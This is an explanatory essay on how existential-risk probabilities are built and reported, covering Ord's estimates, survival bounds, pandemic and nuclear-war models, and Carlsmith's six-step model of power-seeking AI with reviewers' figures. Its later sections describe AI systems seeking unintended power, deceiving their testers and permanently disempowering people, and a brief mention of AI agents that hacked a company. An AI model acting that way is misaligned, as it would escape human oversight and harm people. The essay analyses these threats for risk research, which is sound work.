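# Quantitative models of existential risk: how they are built and how well they communicate

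## What an existential risk estimate is an estimate of

An existential risk estimate is a probability that humanity will die out, or lose its future in some other permanent way, within a given period. Philosophers, scientists and forecasters have published such estimates for decades. The oldest in the database that Aird (2020) compiled dates from 1993, and the causes he covers include asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). For AI alone, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists values from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). People call such a figure a "p(doom)", and they often leave out what counts as doom and by when, so the figures differ partly because people are estimating different things.

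### Event, period and conditions

The broadest event in common use is existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) lists the forms it could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an inescapable dystopia. Permanent disempowerment also counts, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose control of their future and cannot get it back. Extinction is only one form of existential catastrophe and cannot be more probable than the whole category, so a person can consistently give 2% to extinction and 20% to existential catastrophe.

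A global catastrophe kills a large share of the world's people, often set at 10%, but leaves the survivors able to recover. Grey and Segerie use a much looser definition, which requires only that about 10% of the world's population be "affected", and their examples range from the 1918 flu to mass unemployment.

The period an estimate covers is easily lost when the estimate is reported. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% "within the next decade", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The summary above the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade", which had little more than three years left. An estimate for a given period also depends on when the event counts as having happened.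 In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord dates it to the point of no return. By that rule, an asteroid catastrophe happens on the last day a deflection mission could have worked, and warming that ends civilisation in 2200 belongs to this century if the world passes the point of no return before 2100.

The conditions attached to an estimate are the easiest part to drop and can change the figure most. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists three 2019 estimates by the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave of the chance that AI causes significant harm: 60–70% if nobody works on AI safety, 30–40% with a middling effort, and 10–20% with the best effort he could imagine. A campaigner and a sceptic could both quote him correctly but give ranges fifty percentage points apart. A phrase such as "if AI is developed unimpeded" likewise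 turns a forecast into a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has occurred, without giving the probability of the condition itself.

Ord's best-known figure, a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years, already takes into account that humanity may recognize the danger and respond. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his figure for business as usual was about 1 in 3, but he preferred the unconditional number for the headline because "business as usual" was hard to define. Some entries in these lists are not probabilities of an event. The AI researcher Paul Christiano's 10%, from 2019, is the share of the future's expected value that humanity loses by failing to align AI, that is, to make AI systems pursue what people intend. That figure could come from a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half.

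### Frequency and credence

We can check a forecaster who often gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain by counting whether it rained on a sixth of those days. The match between stated probabilities and outcomes is the forecaster's calibration. The data scientist Steven Stern, in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), uses this example to ask what Ord's 1 in 6 could mean, given that extinction leaves nobody to run a second trial. For a few causes, we can at least count a related frequency. Jean-Marc Salotti used the history of impacts on the Moon to put an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's figure for asteroids and comets is 1 in a million, but it covers more than the chance of a hit. AI has no comparable frequency, so the number has to be a credence, a probability that measures how strongly someone believes something.

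Stern advises reading credences as a ranking, so that Ord's table shows only which dangers he thinks are larger. A ranking is too weak for building a model, because ranks cannot be multiplied or added. A credence in the usual sense is a number that obeys the rules of probability and that its holder would revise on new evidence. Stern's point about calibration is stronger, because nobody has the outcomes that would show whether Ord's figures are well calibrated, or will get them in time to be of use.

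One credence can mix two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, as with the next throw of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough, and research can shrink it. Ord gave an example in his February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. Climate sensitivity is the warming that doubling carbon dioxide would cause. For some forty years, scientists thought it likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. The probability of extreme warming fell because scientists had learned more about the planet's sensitivity, which had not itself changed.

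The border between the two kinds can move. Ord puts the chance of a strike by an asteroid ten kilometres across at about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Without observations of particular asteroids, a strike looks like pure luck. Astronomers have now found and tracked what they believe are all the near-Earth asteroids of that size, and none is going to hit in the next hundred years, so the risk this century is at most a hundredth of the average.

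### Three formulas

Most of the arithmetic in this field needs only three formulas. The first turns an annual risk p into the risk R over T years:

R = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p, the chance of getting through T of them in a row is (1 − p)^T, and the risk is whatever remains. To go the other way, from a period to a year, solve for p:

p = 1 − (1 − R)^(1/T)

A 10% risk over ten years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 over a century, which covers all causes, is equivalent to 1 − (5/6)^(1/100), or about 0.18% a year. The first annual rate is nearly six times the second, and if it continued for a century, the cumulative risk would reach 65%. If the same 10% applies only to the three and a third years that were left of "this decade", the annual risk is about 3.1%.

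Aird converted many of the estimates in his database this way. For instance, the philosopher John Leslie's 30% over five centuries becomes about 7% per century. The conversion only standardizes the time period. Aird's estimates of total risk cover different events, including extinction, existential catastrophe and the end of "our present civilization", so their average, about 18% per century, is not the probability of any single event.

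The formula also holds the risk constant from year to year, which is rarely what the estimator believes. Ord said of AI and engineered pandemics that he did not really think they could strike in the next year, though they well might within a hundred. The 0.18% converts his estimate for the century to an annual rate and is not his forecast for any given year. A subtler error comes from using an average when the annual risk is uncertain. Suppose someone is 50% sure that the annual risk is zero and 50% sure that it is 2%. Putting the average, 1%, into the formula gives 63% for a century. The correct answer is about 43%, half of the 87% that a 2% annual risk would give. The 63% is too high because each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the annual risk is zero.

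The second formula is for a catastrophe that needs several steps, all of which must happen:

P = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) × …

Each factor is a conditional probability, so the estimator has to judge it assuming that all the earlier steps have occurred. Ord's 10% figure for AI, for example, is the product of a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future.

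The third covers several independent causes, any one of which would be enough:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If two independent causes each have a 10% chance of producing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%. Adding the two gives 20%, because it double-counts the cases in which both do. Addition is correct only when the causes are mutually exclusive. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whose breakdown AI Impacts reproduces, divided the century's possible outcomes into mutually exclusive scenarios, such as a rogue AI taking control (13%) or a group of people using AI to seize the world (4%), and added up the probabilities of the bad ones.

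### Ord's estimates

The best-known early set of figures is the table in *The Precipice*. It covers existential catastrophe within the hundred years from 2020.

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
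| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other human-made risks (nanotechnology, dystopias and others) | 1 in 50 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

In this table, Ord estimates the chances of an event broader than human extinction. Wiblin mistakenly introduced the table as a list of chances of extinction, and the headline of Stern's article contains the same mistake.

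In the text of the book, he tried to give the scientific figures, such as astronomers' probability of a large impact. For the table, he then added his own judgement on questions those figures leave out, which were whether people could deflect the asteroid, live off stockpiled food, or rebuild. He calls the resulting estimates subjective and does not expect the text to compel readers to share them. He published them because he thought it "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book on these dangers without saying whether a "serious" risk meant one in a million or something much larger. He warns in the caption that each figure "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which for AI gives a range of about 3% to 30%. Aird reasonably found even that range surprisingly confident for a subject with so little evidence.

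The third formula gives a rough check on the total. The eleven causes would combine to 17.8% if they were independent, and simple addition gives 19.0%, compared with Ord's 1 in 6, or 16.7%. The gap means little with inputs this heavily rounded, though the total would also be lower if the causes tended to rise and fall together. More importantly, AI, engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows supply 98% of the sum, while the rows with the best scientific support, on asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, supply almost none of it.

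The table sorts risks by direct cause, so a row can understate how much a danger contributes to the total. Ord put nuclear war at a tenth of a percentage point, yet he thought that great-power war accounts for more than a full point because it makes other catastrophes more likely. The category with the highest estimate, "unaligned AI", is also the vaguest. Aird could not tell whether it covers only systems that seize power to pursue their own goals, or also obedient systems controlled by a tyrant, systems with good goals that make mistakes, and systems that upset the nuclear balance as a side effect. If Ord left some of those out, his full estimate for AI would be higher than 1 in 10.

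Ord has not replaced the numbers. In the 2024 talk he explained that he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed by that much. He thought climate risk had fallen and nuclear risk had risen, and he saw many changes but no clear trend for pandemics and AI. One of his reasons for not raising the AI figure was that language models, unlike the game-playing systems he had in mind when writing the book, are not inherently agents. That reason is now much less convincing. By September 2026 the L.A. Times was describing businesses that let AI agents negotiate their contracts, and a swarm of 700 agents inside OpenAI that had hacked another company.

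### From a bare number to a model

Christiano said of his 10%, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." A critic can answer such a figure only with a different number. A model breaks the figure into inputs that people can dispute one at a time. In 2020 the writer James Fodor answered Ord with an estimate of 0.05% for AI, two hundred times lower, and set out the considerations behind it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah could then object to particular inputs and offer his own, which led to a much higher result. Even Ord's two-step product allows this. Someone who now thinks smarter-than-human AI is almost certain this century, at 95%, and keeps Ord's 20% for what follows, gets 19% and can trace the difference from Ord's 10% to the first input.

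A model lets people update a specific input when new evidence arrives, but its inputs can still be wrong. Ord's 50% and 20% are guesses, just as his 10% was. A model can also miss whole routes to disaster. Fodor's, for example, covered only one.

To estimate an existential risk, a modeller defines the event, the period and the conditions, then picks a structure, such as a chain of steps or a list of competing causes. The inputs come from historical records, measurements or human judgement, including expert surveys. The modeller must then carry the uncertainty in those inputs through to the result and explain the result to people who never saw the assumptions.

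People most often make these estimates to set priorities. Aird noticed that Ord's estimates for two catch-all categories of risk were 20 and 33 times as large as his estimate for nuclear war, and asked whether donors and people choosing careers should shift towards such risks. He added that the figures measure only the size of a problem, not how much a donation would reduce it. Estimates also help people find where they disagree. However, published estimates are far from independent. Many of the people in Aird's database had read one another's figures before giving their own, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

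Evaluating a policy is the hardest use of these estimates because it requires two of them, for the same event and period, that differ only in whether the policy is in place. Gleave's figures come close to this. The difference between his 60–70% and his 10–20% is the effect he expected from the best possible safety work, which a single p(doom) could not have shown.

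## Estimating risk from the historical record

Modellers who want to start from data have no past human extinctions to count, so they instead count the years humans have survived, the deaths in past epidemics and wars, or the times a nuclear war nearly began.

### The survival bound

If the rate of human extinction from natural hazards is a constant m per year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt), the continuous version of (1 − p)^T. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used this formula in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* to rule out high values of m. Fossils from Ethiopia show that our species is at least about 200,000 years old, so rates that would have made surviving that long extremely unlikely are implausible.

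At m = 1 in 14,000, the exponent is 200,000/14,000, or 14.3, and the chance of having survived this long is e^(−14.3), less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, the exponent is 2.3 and the chance is 10%. In general, a modeller picks the lowest survival chance L that still seems credible and solves for the upper bound on the rate, m = ln(1/L)/t. A record ten times as long lowers the bound tenfold, so the result depends on where the modeller starts counting.

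| Start of the record | Years | Highest yearly rate if L is 10% | Highest yearly rate if L is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Moroccan fossils | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

L is the probability of survival given the rate, which differs from the probability of the rate given survival. Calculating the second requires a prior, the credence given to each rate before looking at the evidence. If the prior is spread evenly over all rates, the probability that the true rate is above a given value equals L at that value, so there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. A prior that favours low rates makes this chance smaller.

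Over a century, the two bounds in the top row come to about 0.11% and 0.7%. The natural hazards in Ord's table add up to 0.02%, well below both. That total slightly exceeds the tightest bound, 0.011% from the two-million-year record, but Ord's figures also include outcomes other than extinction.

The bound covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has identified, whereas a sum of separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars may leave some out. The separate estimates are still useful as a check, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found them broadly consistent with the bound. The highest of the median extinction rates they cite for mammals is 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. Eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material may recur every 17,000 years. If each were enough to end the species, the annual risk would exceed the 1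 in 87,000 bound. However, people lived through the most severe eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

The argument works only for hazards that have stayed constant or declined over those 200,000 years. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With t = 81 and L = 10%, the same formula rules out only yearly extinction rates above 2.8%, so the risk per century could still be as high as 94%.

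Some hazards are only partly natural. A new disease might once have killed off a single isolated population, but air travel can now spread it worldwide. The historical bound is still informative for such hazards. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for the yearly risk of extinction from a natural disease implies that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the tightest bound is right.

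### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that people who estimate risks from past frequencies systematically underestimate the risk of any catastrophe that would have prevented observers from existing, because only observers whose past lacks such a catastrophe can examine the record. Even if giant impacts had sterilised most planets like ours, the inhabitants of the remaining planets would find no sterilising impact in their own past, just as they would if such impacts were rare.

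The survival bound could be biased if humans needed a very long time to develop science. Anyone able to date fossils would then find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias by adding a second random event to their model, the arrival of people who could make scientific observations. They then computed the likelihoods only for histories in which that event came before extinction.

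If the event can happen by chance at any time, the bias is small. Even if the expected wait far exceeds 200,000 years, the 1 in 87,000 bound loosens only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 bound to about 1 in 12,000. The bias is small because in a very dangerous world, the few lineages that reach science reach it early. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, a typical scientist would look back on about 1,000 years of history, far less than the 200,000 or more that we look back on.

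The bias becomes severe only if science needs a nearly fixed amount of time to develop. Suppose it takes exactly 195,000 years. Then anyone who does science belongs to a species that has already survived that long, so only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. A yearly extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 would fit the record easily, with a likelihood of 61%.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject the fixed-time model because cultural change depends so much on chance. Artwork and advanced tools appear in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but similar behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. That gap of more than 100,000 years between human communities makes it hard to accept the model's assumption that early science was almost impossible, though evidence from art and tools bears on science only by analogy.

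The philosopher Teruji Thomas goes further and denies that the record is biased in this way at all. Rose (2024) shared his paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called Trammell worked through the reasoning with small numbers. Start with a 50% credence that the chance of catastrophe in each period is one half, and a 50% credence that it is zero. One period passes and nothing happens. By Bayes' rule, the credence in the dangerous hypothesis should fall to

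(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3.

The calculation is the same if the event is harmless, such as rain. Defending the extreme form of the shadow would require keeping the probability at one half after surviving. Trammell could construct a rule that gives this result by first fixing the period one lives in and then considering only the worlds that have observers in that period. He did not think anyone endorses such a rule.

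In the same thread, Lukas Finnveden found a case where a small difference remains. It requires several planets and the assumption that one should reason as if one were drawn at random from all the observers who exist. In his example, the credence falls to 38.5%, compared with 35.7% under a rival assumption that gives more weight to worlds with more observers. Trammell attributed this remaining difference to the doomsday argument, a separate puzzle about how many people will live after us. Finnveden agreed, but still thought a shadow could appear if one compared oneself only with people at the same stage of their civilisation's history.

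Thomas's argument seems right on the main point. A past frequency of zero is a bad estimate of a risk, as Ćirković and colleagues say, but it is an equally bad estimate of the chance of rain after a dry month. In both cases, a better estimate starts from a prior and falls as the quiet period lengthens.

### Extrapolating the tail

Epidemics and wars have happened often enough for researchers to sort them by size, fit a curve, and extend it past the largest event on record. The usual curve is a power law, in which the chance of an event larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). An event ten times as large is 10^α times as rare, so a small α means a heavy tail, with extreme events more common than intuition suggests. If α is below 1, the theoretical average is infinite. In practice, the observed average death toll keeps jumping as larger events occur and never settles.

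Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, compiled 395 epidemics that began between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls. They left out later ones, and any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, to keep medicine from distorting the pattern. They measured each epidemic's intensity i, in deaths per thousand of the world's people per year. The share of epidemics more intense than i is, in their fit,

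H(i) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × (i − 0.001)/0.0113)^(−1/1.40).

The 0.38 is the share of epidemics above their cut-off of 0.001, which today would be about 8,000 deaths a year. For large i, the formula is a power law with α = 0.71.

The 1918 influenza, the most intense epidemic on record, had an intensity of 5.7. The formula gives H(5.7) = 0.0035, so about one epidemic in 290 is at least as intense. Calculating a yearly risk also requires the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the period. At the 2000–2019 rate, Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic like that of 1918 once in 400 years. With the same tail but the rate from around 1918, the figure is once in 91 years.

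The estimated rarity of an epidemic like COVID-19 depends on whether one counts the deaths that occurred or those that might have occurred without lockdowns and other restrictions. Its observed intensity was 0.33, which corresponds to once in 59 years. Without restrictions, it might have killed up to eight times as many people, and an epidemic of that intensity is expected once in 209 years. A person who lives to 100 has a 38% chance of experiencing an epidemic of this higher intensity, by the first formula in the previous section.

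Extrapolating the same curve far beyond the data gives an epidemic ten times as intense as 1918 about once every 2,100 years. An epidemic with an intensity of 1,000, enough to kill everyone within a year, would occur about once every 16,000 years. In a conference abstract from the same year, Marani and colleagues themselves estimated a timescale of less than 12,000 years for a pandemic that kills most of humanity, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to develop and begin distributing.

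The survival bound casts doubt on this estimate, because if pandemics had wiped out humanity at a rate of 1 in 16,000 a year, our chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about four in a million. Either the tail falls more steeply somewhere beyond the intensity of the 1918 influenza, or modern travel and crowding have created a danger that early humans never faced. The epidemic data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because an intensity of 1,000 is 175 times the highest value in them. They also include no engineered pandemics, whose risk Ord estimated at more than 300 times that of natural ones.

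In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), Cirillo and Taleb used total deaths over some 2,500 years and found an even heavier tail, which they described as a potentially existential risk. They had developed their method for war casualties in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). A power law gives some probability to killing more people than exist, so they fit the tail to a transformed version of the data that has no upper limit and then convert back. The resulting expected loss is large but finite.

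Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that the same data fit a log-normal about as well, meaning a distribution in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. He fitted the log-normal to all the epidemics, starting from 1,000 deaths, and a power law with α = 0.344 to those with more than about 33,000 deaths. Standard tests rejected neither fit. His fitted values imply the following for epidemics that kill more than 33,000 people.

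| Share that kill more than | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 31% | 34% |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| 1 billion | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 billion | 1.4% | 0.06% |

The curves nearly agree at a million deaths, where there are many historical cases, but they differ by a factor of about 25 at a death toll equal to the present world population. Neither figure for that toll is believable as it stands, because both curves leave out the limit used in Cirillo and Taleb's method.

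The modeller must also choose the cut-off, which the data do not determine. If it is low, many small outbreaks determine the slope of a line that the modeller then uses for enormous ones, but a high cut-off leaves only a few events to fit. Marani and colleagues found that their estimates barely changed for cut-offs between 0.0005 and 0.02, which is reassuring, though the uncertainty grew quickly as they raised the cut-off and discarded data.

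Cirillo and Taleb concluded that nobody should plan for a pandemic using its expected death toll, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact curve, which is disputed. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, adds that an epidemic's growth rate can be thin-tailed even when its death toll is fat-tailed. An outbreak that grows by 12% a day is six times as large after 100 days as one that grows by 10%, so a small error in forecasting the growth rate can cause a large error in forecasting deaths.

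### False alarms and near misses

A nuclear war between the United States and Russia has never happened, but some of the steps that could lead to one have. Engineers face the same situation with nuclear power plants and spacecraft, and they estimate the chance of an unprecedented accident from the sequences of failures that could cause it. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues for applying this method to nuclear deterrence, though he sees "significant challenges" in doing so.

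In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimated the risk of one route to war, in which a country mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches what it believes is a counter-attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes through AND and OR junctions. The modeller adds the yearly rates of alternative causes at an OR junction, and multiplies a rate by the probability of each further condition at an AND junction.

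The steps follow American procedure. A warning from one sensor leads to a Missile Display Conference, where operators investigate. If a second type of sensor confirms the warning, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If that ends with high confidence in the threat, it becomes a Missile Attack Conference, where the president decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues assumed that Russia's system works in much the same way.

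| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences | 43 to 255 a year | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences | none in four of the years, two in each of the others | US counts, 1977–1983 |
| Chance of a US–Russia crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | one to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches, in calm times | 1 in 3 on average | one case, with no launch |
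| Chance that a leader launches, in a crisis | anything from 0 to 1 | no cases |

For events with no recorded failures, Barrett and colleagues started from a prior in which every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely, then updated it on the n occasions when nothing went wrong. The mean of the resulting distribution is 1/(n + 2), which gives 1/2 for no cases and 1/3 for one. The one case was in 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian scientific rocket and Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response.

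In a crisis, the tree includes another route, in which a single warning could be enough if operators fail to resolve it before the leader has to decide. If they need y minutes on average and have w minutes, the chance of failure is e^(−w/y). Russian operators who need an average of 3.5 minutes and have 16, as they might for missiles launched from American soil, fail about 1% of the time. For missiles launched from a submarine near the coast, w is practically zero, so they almost always fail.

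Barrett and colleagues then ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing the inputs at random from their ranges. The average yearly probability of inadvertent war was 2% and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that no leader would ever launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average was 1% and the median 0.3%, with a 90% range from 0.001% to 5%. These are probabilities of a mistaken launch, and much more would have to go wrong to cause extinction.

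The number of false alarms has little effect on the result, as a rough hand calculation for the calm-times branch shows. If the two countries together hold about 1.7 Threat Assessment Conferences a year, they held about 63 in the 37 years the model covers. With no promotions to the top level, the average chance of promotion is 1/65. The yearly risk is 1.7 × 1/65 × 1/3, or about 0.9%. If there were half as many alarms, the chance of promotion would nearly double, because fewer alarms would have passed harmlessly, and the yearly risk would fall only to about 0.8%.

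Barrett and colleagues noticed this effect when they varied the alarm rates in the full model. So this part of the estimate depends mostly on the 37 years without a top-level alarm from such a cause and on the 1 in 3 chance that a leader would launch. A reader who thinks a leader would launch only once in 100 such alarms gets 0.03% a year from the same counts.

The absence of war also does little to test the model. Thirty-seven years without one would justify rejecting only an average risk above 8% a year, and the model's whole range is below that. Barrett and colleagues give more weight to ranges and trends than to any particular figure. They suspect some of their inputs are too high, while the routes to war they left out would push the total up. The alarm counts were also about thirty years old, because the US has not published any since the mid-1980s.

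The model is more useful for comparing policies. When both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which gives operators more time, the median falls from 0.9% to 0.3%. Both figures depend on the same guesses about leaders, so the comparison is less sensitive to those guesses than either figure alone.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) widens the approach to 14 scenarios, including deliberate first strikes and conventional wars that escalate, and collects 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war. It does not calculate a probability, because that would require judging how close each incident came, and historians disagree. For example, an analyst could count one incident from the Cuban Missile Crisis as a near-catastrophe or as almost nothing, depending on which account they accept.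 American ships dropped depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. In one account, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. In another, Arkhipov only helped calm the captain, and the submarine was never close to firing.

Baum and colleagues also warn against the simplest estimate, one nuclear war in 72 years, because in 1945 only one country had nuclear weapons and so had no nuclear retaliation to fear. They add that we could only have observed a history without a civilisation-ending war. This is the anthropic shadow argument again, which fails if Thomas is right, but their other objections do not depend on it.

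Baum and colleagues describe an earlier model by Hellman, which multiplies four inputs to estimate the annual probability that a crisis like the Cuban one leads to full-scale nuclear war. Hellman assumed 0.06 initiating events a year, a one-third chance that such an event becomes a crisis, a 10–50% chance that the crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10–50% chance that this use escalates to full-scale war. This gives a probability of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Baum and colleagues object that the first two inputs should also be ranges, since the 0.06 comes from only three events in fifty years. Slightly different luck could have produced one event or five, which would widen the range to 0.007–0.8%.

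## Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps

Hellman could base at least one of his inputs on a count of past events. A model of an AI catastrophe uses the same multiplication, but almost every input is a judgement, so how the modeller divides the catastrophe into steps can greatly change the answer. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote the standard example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). A dozen reviewers and a panel of forecasters have since given their own probabilities for his six steps, so we can see where they disagree.

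### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power over people would affect those plans. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He worries that such systems will seek power nobody meant them to have, because their objectives are flawed.

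| Step | What has to be true by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
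| High-impact failure | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for timelines is Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. He gave a 20% chance that incentives to build systems that plan would not be strong, because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the work well enough that few people would need one that plans. On alignment difficulty, he expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions. But this step covers only the conditions a system would meet in use, and he thought that training hard against visible misbehaviour might help a lot. He also expected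 ordinary testing to catch many problems before deployment, unless a system deceived its testers.

A trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to occur first and serve as warnings, but he also expected the least careful companies or countries to use risky systems anyway and put pressure on the rest. He gave disempowerment only a 40% chance because a trillion-dollar disaster is very far from a permanent loss of human control.

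Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that skip one of the steps, such as one caused by a misaligned system that somebody deploys by accident. The estimate excludes catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power. He tried low and high values for every step, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

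In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave no new numbers for the steps in his note on the change, so a reader cannot tell which estimates he had revised. Doubling any one of the 40% inputs would have been enough to explain the increase.

Rewording a step can change the event it describes. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) pairs Carlsmith's premises with similar claims, but its claim about power-seeking requires only that some capable, misaligned systems seek power to achieve their goals, with no trillion-dollar damage threshold. More futures meet this condition than meet Carlsmith's, so a modeller who adopts the new wording cannot reuse Carlsmith's 65% estimate.

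### Where the estimates diverge

The twelve reviewers' totals range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. The higher figure is nearly four million times the lower. Six of the twelve totals were 2% or less. The table compares some of the reviewers with Carlsmith and with a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

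| Step | Carlsmith | Super-forecasters | Daniel Kokotajlo | David Wallace | Anonymous reviewer | David Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% | 77% | 10% | 90% | 75% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% |
| High-impact failure | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% | 10% | 30% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% |
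| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | no answer | 70% | 98% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.00002% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% |

Wallace and the anonymous reviewer both estimated the risk at 2%, but for opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but thought misaligned ones would probably do enormous damage. The anonymous reviewer was nearly sure the systems would be feasible, but thought people would almost certainly prevent the damage. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's other answers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the reviewer's 2.5%.

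The superforecasters' answers come from a project that the forecasting company Good Judgment ran with funding from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, and last updated their answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

The superforecasters' answers to the first three steps multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, so they thought it more likely that people would want to build these systems and would find them hard to align. On the last three steps, his answers multiply to 25% and theirs to 0.5%, about 50 times lower. Their answers were lower by a factor of 8 on disempowerment, 2.6 on high-impact failure, and 2.4 on catastrophe. Combining the superforecasters' answers to the first three steps with Carlsmith's answers to the last three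 gives 10.3%, double his original total.

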